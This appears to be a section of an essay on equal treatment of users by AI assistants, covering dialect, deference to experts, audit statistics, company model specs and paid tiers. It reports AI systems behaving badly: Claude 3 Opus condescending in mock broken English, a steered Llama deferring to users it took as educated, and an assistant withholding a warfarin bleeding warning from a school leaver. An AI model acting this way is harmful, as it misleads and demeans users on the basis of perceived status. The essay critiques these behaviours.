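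The words a user chooses are better evidence of which terms they know than their perceived status is. Someone who asks about "concurrent use" has shown that they know the phrase, so an assistant can use it in the reply without assuming anything about what educated people know.

Leaving out the bleeding risk fails on every question. The user's schooling doesn't affect how the two drugs interact, the user didn't mention it to get less information, and nobody could decently give it as the reason for the omission. Claude 3 Opus did give a similar reason when it told a user that a question's terminology was outside their experience of village life.

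Withholding a fact can be well meant, perhaps to spare someone worry. Philosophers call this kind of treatment paternalistic discrimination, which means conferring a benefit on someone because of a trait and without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of banning women from a job that seems dangerous. On one account, the women lose authority over their own affairs. The school leaver loses the same authority if an assistant withholds the risk because it decides that knowing would only confuse them.

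### Protecting children

Children are the strongest case for treating users differently without their agreement. If a fifteen-year-old mentions a maths exam and asks for instructions for a dangerous stunt, an assistant can reasonably withhold them because age is relevant to the request. Saying "we don't give this to people under 16" is no more insulting than setting a minimum age for driving. An age limit also doesn't create a permanent lower class, because children grow out of it.

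Even if it is fine to adapt to children, guessing which users are children can be insulting. An assistant that treats short sentences and poor spelling as signs of youth will mistake some adults for children, likely those with little schooling, those with learning disabilities and those still learning English. Other people already treat these adults like children.

Protecting children justifies withholding only information that would be dangerous for them to have. A fifteen-year-old who takes warfarin needs the warning about bleeding as much as an adult does.

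### More detail for a clinician

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a nurse on a heart ward. How does ibuprofen change the bleeding risk?" The job is relevant, and the nurse presumably mentioned it to get a more technical answer. But if the assistant stores that fact and brings it into a later conversation about the nurse's divorce, it is using a fact that isn't relevant there and that the nurse didn't share for that purpose.

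The person who gets less detail deserves an explanation too. "You didn't say you were a nurse" is acceptable if anyone can get the detail by asking, but harder to accept if only people who say they are nurses can get it. The assistant can't check that claim in an ordinary chat, so such a rule would favour people who know what to claim over honest patients.

### Replying in the user's dialect

An assistant should understand a user's dialect, but that doesn't mean it should imitate it. Oh and colleagues at Amazon and the South Korean university KAIST asked linguists and native speakers to review lists of grammatical features recorded for different national Englishes and say how common each feature was and whether a model should use it. Depending on the variety, respondents thought models should avoid up to 90% of the features.

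The researchers then generated two versions of an assistant's replies. One used the full range of features that speakers use, and the other used only those that the annotators considered suitable for a model. Native speakers of Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English compared 100 pairs for each variety. On average, they preferred the more restrained reply in 80.65% of pairs and the one with the full range of features in 4.23%. Irish speakers preferred the restrained reply 99% of the time. Indian speakers did so only 53% of the time, mostly because they often had no preference.

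The judges' comments help explain the result. A Scottish judge objected to a model copying "like", "ye" or "youse", and an Irish one found the marked replies too colloquial. The restrained replies still used local rather than American spelling and vocabulary, such as "car parks" for Australians, and a Nigerian judge approved of "organise" with an s.

The preference may be partly due to the instructions. In an earlier comparison, the researchers told judges that a model generally shouldn't use nonstandard constructions, and they say this comparison repeated that procedure. They also didn't offer these judges a reply in plain American English, so the result is good evidence that people dislike exaggerated imitation, but not that they want some dialect in the reply. The comparison didn't include African American English or Singlish.

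A user's dialect can help an assistant work out what they mean and which local words they will understand. But people who write in dialect are rarely asking the assistant to imitate it. Many would feel mocked if it told them, "I wrote 'youse' because you sound Scottish." It's different if the user asks for a reply in dialect or wants help finishing their own message, which should sound like them.

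### How much should an expert's disagreement count?

Sometimes a clinician disagrees with the assistant rather than wanting more detail. Some of the deference researchers have measured in models is plainly excessive, but ignoring the clinician would also be a mistake, because a reliable person's opinion is evidence.

Suppose a model is 85% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and it gets 850 out of 1,000 such questions right. The user, who is right 90% of the time, disagrees with the model. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the user is just as likely to be wrong when the model is right as when it is wrong.

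On the 850 questions the model gets right, the user is wrong 10% of the time and so disagrees 85 times. On the 150 the model gets wrong, the user is right 90% of the time and so disagrees 135 times. That makes 220 disagreements, and the model is right in 85 of them, or 39%. If *r* is the proportion of questions the user gets right, the general formula is:

Model's new confidence = 0.85 × (1 − *r*) ÷ [0.85 × (1 − *r*) + 0.15 × *r*]

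For a user who is right 60% of the time, this gives 0.34 ÷ 0.43, or 79%. If the model is equally likely to be talking to either kind of user, we can add together 1,000 questions from each.

| User | Disagreements | Model is right in | Model's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 220 | 85 | 39% |
| Right 60% of the time | 430 | 340 | 79% |
| Could be either, at even odds | 650 | 425 | 65% |

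The last figure is above 59%, the midpoint between 39% and 79%. Less reliable users disagree with the model more often, so the disagreement is a sign that this user may be one of them.

Some deference is therefore reasonable. When a user is known to be right 90% of the time, the model should lean towards their answer while still explaining why its own answer differed. The less reliable user's disagreement should also count, lowering the model's confidence from 85% to 79%. Reliability depends on the question, so someone who left school at sixteen but has taken warfarin for ten years may know more about their own test results than a surgeon who has just met them.

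An assistant rarely knows how reliable a user is, though, and tone is a poor guide. Suppose polished prose is twice as common among reliable users as among others. If the odds were even to begin with, a user who writes that way is twice as likely to be reliable as not, but this lowers the model's confidence in its answer only from 65% to 59%. A cue would have to be more than five times as common among reliable users to justify switching answers. Polished prose is unlikely to be that informative, because it reflects schooling and dialect at least as much as knowledge of the subject. Giving it too much weight would also add to the tendency Moreau describes to find some groups easier to believe than others.

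An unverified title may be better evidence of expertise than tone, but anyone can type one, including someone trying to win an argument. A real expert can also be wrong, especially outside their own field. If the user gives a reason, the model can examine it instead of guessing how much weight to give the title.

An assistant should not abandon a well-established fact because of either cue. If it is correctly 99.9% sure, disagreement from someone who is right 90% of the time should lower its confidence only to 99.1%. A nurse who says that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together, and gives no evidence beyond the job title, should still get the warning about bleeding. If the nurse adds that a consultant has approved both drugs for one patient and is monitoring them closely, the assistant has learned something about that patient, but the general risk is unchanged.

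## What would equal treatment require in practice?

The three-question test suits someone comparing one pair of answers, but a company whose assistant serves millions of people needs a standard its engineers can test. That standard could be identical answers, equal accuracy and completeness, equal benefit, or equal standing, though none of these is enough alone. The most workable choice is probably to combine equal accuracy and completeness in an answer's content with equal standing in how the assistant treats the reader.

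### Four standards

| Standard | Forbids | Permits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | Any difference caused by an identity cue | The same poor answer for everyone | Users who need a different explanation |
| Equal accuracy and completeness | Wrong or missing facts for one group | Different wording, length and tone | Insults, and answers the reader can't follow |
| Equal benefit | Answers that only some users can act on | Extra help for those who need it | Users' right to decide for themselves |
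| Equal standing | Condescension, selective candour, brushing off some users' objections | Adapting in ways the user asked for | Honest mistakes that mostly affect one group |

Requiring identical answers would be the easiest standard to test and would spare the company from deciding which differences are justified. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, the standard would require the same mix of replies for every user. But it would stop the assistant from giving a technical answer to a nurse who mentioned their job to get one, and it would treat a fifteen-year-old like an adult. It works better as a screening test, where a gap between two users' answers is a good reason to look more closely.

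A company might promise only to treat similar users similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was the dominant idea of equality from Plato and Aristotle onwards, but it gave critics of social inequality little help, because people could always reply that slaves or the poor weren't similar to their superiors. Rousseau thought this reply was circular, because people took the inequalities around them to be natural and used them to justify the institutions that had produced them.

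Usage data could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose an assistant gives short answers to people with little schooling. These users ask few follow-up questions because they don't know what the answers left out, and the developer concludes that they like short answers.

The answer that left out the warning about warfarin would fail a standard of equal accuracy and completeness. To test for this, someone has to decide in advance what a complete answer contains. For the warfarin question, pharmacists might list the bleeding risk, a safer painkiller and the warning signs, and auditors would then check every answer against that list, regardless of wording. But Claude 3 Opus's reply in imitation broken English would pass, because it correctly identified a bar graph.

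An answer can also be complete and still useless to the person who asked. Suppose 100 professionals and 100 school leavers read the same accurate paragraph, and 90 of the professionals but only 60 of the school leavers realise they should avoid ibuprofen. An audit of benefit would find a gap of 30 percentage points that an accuracy audit would miss. Equal benefit is also the only one of these standards that counts the losses of people who don't know what to ask.

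But benefit depends on things the company doesn't control. Someone whose sister is a nurse gains less from a good answer about warfarin than someone who has nobody to ask, and it would be absurd to give the first person a worse answer or call the difference unfair. A standard of equal benefit also invites paternalism. If anxious users did better on average when an assistant spared them the details, a company could cite the standard as a reason to withhold them.

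Treating users as equals means being equally candid with them, giving their objections the same hearing and not condescending to anyone. If a short story is dull, the assistant should be as willing to say so to a professor as to a cleaner. It should recheck its answer whoever objects, and accept a good reason from anybody. It can still give more weight to a reliable person's disagreement, because that is better evidence.

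Auditors could test for equal treatment by having two users make the same corrections for the same stated reasons, with half of the corrections right and half wrong. The steered version of Llama would have given in too easily to the user it took to be educated and rejected many valid corrections from the other. But an assistant that passes this test can still fail a speaker of African American English by answering a maths problem politely and sincerely but incorrectly.

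### Would equal disrespect be equality?

An assistant that flattered or patronised everybody would pass any test that only compares how it treats different users. Philosophers disagree about whether people who disrespect each other equally are relating as equals.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that people who disrespect each other equally can still be social equals. Bengtson's *Unjust Equal Relations* uses an account of social standing that suggests the same. On this account, a person's standing depends on how much power they have, how far others generally comply with their requests, and how much consideration they attract for attributes such as race or wealth. Two people who don't differ in any of these relate as social equals. Neighbours who sneer at each other equally often and with the same effect would therefore seem to be equals.

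This doesn't make the sneering acceptable. Bengtson points out that someone who thinks justice requires more than equality can call an equal relationship unjust because it violates another requirement. On this view, the neighbours fail to show respect, which is a different fault from inequality. An advantage of this view is that the word "equality" doesn't have to cover everything that can go wrong between people.

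According to the encyclopedia, mutual infantilising is not egalitarian. Each neighbour claims to be above the other, and it does seem odd to say that two false claims to superiority add up to a relationship between equals. Bengtson's account of *moral* equality gives this view some support. On that account, each person must give the other's interests and freedom to choose the same basic weight as their own, and people who treat each other as children don't do that. The neighbours may therefore be social equals who fail to relate as moral equals, in which case the two sides are partly arguing about which kind of equality they mean.

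When an assistant patronises everyone, though, the condescension is one-sided, so it isn't really mutual disrespect. The users remain equal to each other, but the company treats them all as less able to judge than the people who designed the assistant. It also has power over them that they don't have over it. If the company is a party to the relation, even Lippert-Rasmussen's side has grounds to call that relation unequal.

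The disagreement over whether condescending to every user is a failure of equality or of respect makes little difference to what an auditor should do. Either way, only a test that judges each answer on its own can detect the condescension.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant 1,000 factual questions twice, once with profile A, a user with a degree, and once with profile B, a user who left school at sixteen. Everything else stays the same. These are invented results:

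| | B's answer is right | B's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is right | 730 | 70 |
| A's answer is wrong | 30 | 170 |

An assistant answers the same 1,000 questions for two user profiles, giving A 800 right answers and B 760. It is right for both profiles on 730 questions and wrong for both on 170. Only the other 100, which it gets right for just one profile, can show whether it favours A or B.

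If the profile made no difference, each of those 100 questions would be as likely to favour B as A, like a coin toss. The expected split would be 50–50, with a standard deviation of 5. The actual split is 70–30, which is four standard deviations away. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results like these, expresses this as a single number:

(70 − 30)² ÷ (70 + 30) = 1,600 ÷ 100 = 16

The statistic is 16, the square of the four standard deviations. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 16 less than once in 10,000 audits. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 800 with 760 as if they came from two separate sets of questions would get only about 4.7.

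A statistic of 16 is strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't measure its size. The best estimate is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to six. The result also applies only to these two profiles. The MIT tests showed that rewriting one biography can move a score by ten points, so a serious audit needs many versions of each profile. An auditor who compares 20 groups should also expect about one false alarm at the 5% level, even if the assistant treats them all alike.

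The test can also miss a real effect. If the 100 questions had split 50–50, the statistic would be zero, even if A had received better answers about medicine and B better answers about football. Auditors should therefore look separately at the questions where a mistake could hurt someone.

Now suppose the company wants to pass. It could improve B's answers on 40 of the 70 questions that only A got right, so that both profiles would score 800. Or it could spoil A's answers on the same 40 questions, so that both would score 760. Either way, the 60 questions that only one profile still got right would split 30–30, and the statistic would fall to zero.

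The second method is levelling down, because A loses 40 correct answers and B gains nothing. McNemar's test doesn't distinguish between the two methods. An easy safeguard is to publish each profile's score before and after the change and reject any repair that lowers one of them without a good reason.

Taking something away from the favoured group isn't always levelling down. If an assistant stops agreeing with doctors when they are wrong, doctors lose some deference but get better answers. A company could also reasonably stop giving famous users extra computing power and use it for everybody else.

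The audit doesn't measure manner, so all 760 of B's correct answers could be condescending, for example by joking about village life. To check for this, the auditor would need people to read each answer without knowing which profile it went to and judge whether it talks down to the reader. Some of these judges should belong to the groups in question, because people who have never experienced a particular kind of condescension may not notice it. A model could do the first round of reading, but in OpenAI's name study, GPT-4o's ratings matched people's ratings much less closely for some ethnic groups than for gender.

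### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows both companies, says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh fairness, justice and equality among other values. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but Claude should refuse instructions to demean users in ways they wouldn't want or to discriminate against them illegally. The law seldom treats little schooling as a protected characteristic, so the rule against demeaning users protects people with little schooling more than the rule against illegal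 discrimination does.

Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify more latitude on a question about maximum doses. A business can also tell Claude to believe what its users say about their jobs.

This method gives the right result for warfarin. Of a thousand people who take warfarin, mention leaving school at sixteen and ask about ibuprofen, nearly all need to know about the bleeding risk. The method is less reliable for tone. If most of the thousand would like simpler words, the best single policy may be to simplify for all of them, but the rest could resent an answer based on a guess about their group. Writing plainly and offering more detail would avoid this problem.

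Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter users, and it counts needless caveats and uninvited moralising as faults. Claude should adjust its answers when there are real signs that a user is a child, but it shouldn't assume so on inconclusive evidence. That should keep adults with poor spelling from being treated as children.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

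Some of the most relevant commitments predate the October revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI promised that people would have easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" from its models, which surely includes a warning about a dangerous drug combination. It also ruled out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Both promises are among the red-line principles that, according to Mowshowitz, the revision left unchanged.

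The same set includes OpenAI's promise that personalisation will never override any rule in the Spec stronger than a "guideline", the weakest kind. Contextual cues or a user's history can override a guideline without anyone asking, while stronger rules can be overridden only by an explicit instruction, or not at all. So a user's perceived status may affect behaviour that a guideline covers, but it shouldn't affect behaviour covered by a stronger rule.

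Objectivity has this firmer protection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks the user wants to hear it. This forbids sycophancy in which a model guesses someone's politics and agrees with them.

OpenAI also added guidance on memory to the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, a comparison with the August version by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The model must separate what users said from what it inferred about them, and it should remember their corrections so that they don't have to repeat themselves. It also must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

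In one of OpenAI's new examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would take that request too far. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. This is a good model for how to treat every user, because the decision depends on what the user says rather than on GPT's opinion of them. Mowshowitz complains, though, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

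OpenAI's treatment of style is more worrying. It removed most of its detailed rules about style and wants GPT to adapt to each person's preferences. This is fine when people state them, but when they don't, a model may guess from their dialect or schooling. The mock broken English that Claude 3 Opus used shows how badly such guesses can turn out. The rule about separating statements from inferences should help, if the model applies it to tone as well as to facts. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI dropped words such as "kindness", and doubts that loving humanity was ever a matter of style.

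Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so only tests can show how they treat people. OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, include the name test, which compares male and female names. Anthropic's system cards for its 2025 models reported results on BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes about the people in a short story. Neither test would show whether an assistant gives school leavers worse medical answers.

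### Who gets to check?

If developers' power is a problem because they don't have to answer for how they use it, good rules and good scores won't fully solve it. Users also need ways to find out how an assistant treats them, and to object.

The simplest measure is to let people see and correct what an assistant has stored about them, and switch off its memory. OpenAI's new rules say GPT must not make unsupported claims about what it has saved, deleted or forgotten, which is a minimum condition for these controls to work. Chen and colleagues went further and designed a dashboard to show users a model's internal estimates of their characteristics, such as social class, and let them change those estimates.

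These controls have limits. A user can delete "left school at sixteen" from an assistant's memory, but the assistant may still infer their education from the spelling in their next message. The controls also give the most help to people who know they exist. Users who view their own stored profile still can't see what answer another user would have got.

Outside auditors can detect unequal treatment if they can run thousands of paired requests that differ only in the user's apparent status. They need access to the finished product, with its memory and hidden instructions, because a test of the bare model could miss differences in treatment that those features cause. They should also be free to publish what they find, because an audit that the company commissions, edits and keeps private doesn't make the company answerable to anyone.

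Loss of privacy is the hardest problem to avoid. To learn whether real users with little schooling get worse answers, someone has to find out which users they are. If a group makes up 1% of users, finding 1,000 of its members by random sampling means asking about 100,000 people for personal details that many would rather keep private. The company could then misuse the data or lose it. Testing with invented profiles avoids this, but the messages written for them don't read like those of real people. A reasonable compromise is to recruit paid volunteers who agree to share their background with an independent body, which gives the company only the results.

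Affected groups could also have a say in the rules. OpenAI has compared the public's judgements of answers with rankings by a model that applied the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on the fairness principle. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes.

An average like that can hide the views of the people who matter most. Suppose speakers of a dialect make up 5% of those consulted and reject every ranking, while everyone else agrees 84% of the time. The overall figure would still be about 80%. Speakers of African American English, or people who left school early, need a separate consultation on the questions that affect them, and the company should have to explain publicly why it rejects any of their requests. That takes time, and members of a group will often disagree. Some will want an assistant that adapts to their dialect,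 while others will want it never to mention how they speak.

Some of these protections would make assistants less convenient to use. Someone who switches off memory has to tell the assistant again that they take warfarin, and it is more dangerous for the assistant not to know that than not to know their job. People should therefore be able to keep some facts and delete others, because a single switch for everything makes them choose between privacy and good advice.

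### Do paid tiers breach equality?

Many assistants come in free and paid versions, and the paid versions may offer a stronger model, longer answers or more use per day. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that AI should be "fair, safe, and freely available". If a company gives subscribers better answers than non-subscribers, it isn't giving them equal treatment, though it may still be treating them as equals.

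In the company's defence, a price list isn't a judgement about anybody, and relational egalitarians don't generally object when a café charges extra for a larger coffee. Both users can see the prices, and the free user knows that a better version exists, unlike the school leaver in the warfarin case. Computing power also costs money, and subscriptions may pay for the free service.

However, the gap between a company's larger and smaller models can be large. In *The Dialect Tax*, the larger Llama model scored nearly 18 percentage points higher than the smaller one on reasoning problems in Standard English. That is about three times the smaller model's gap between Standard and African American English, so a company that offered the smaller model to people who couldn't pay would create a bigger inequality than the dialect bias it was trying to remove. The gap varies, though, and GPT-5.5 scored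 only one point higher than its mini version on the same problems.

In Anderson's view, people have a claim to what they need to function as equals, but not to every luxury. This suggests that companies can reserve faster replies, longer documents and more images for users who pay, but that warnings about serious danger, honest answers and a fair hearing should be the same in every version. If the free model is too weak to answer a medical question reliably, it should tell the user so and say where to get help, or the company should pass the question to the stronger model.

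OpenAI's promise to provide safety-critical information covers its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. It encourages, but doesn't require, outside businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles. It gives these businesses wide latitude because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition offers little protection to someone whose clinic or benefits office has already chosen the chatbot.

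A company would also fail to treat users as equals if it used perceived status to decide who gets a good answer. Charging everyone the same published price for a stronger model is ordinary commerce, but secretly giving a weaker model to free users who sound poor, because they seem unlikely to subscribe, would clearly create the unequal standing that Anderson describes.
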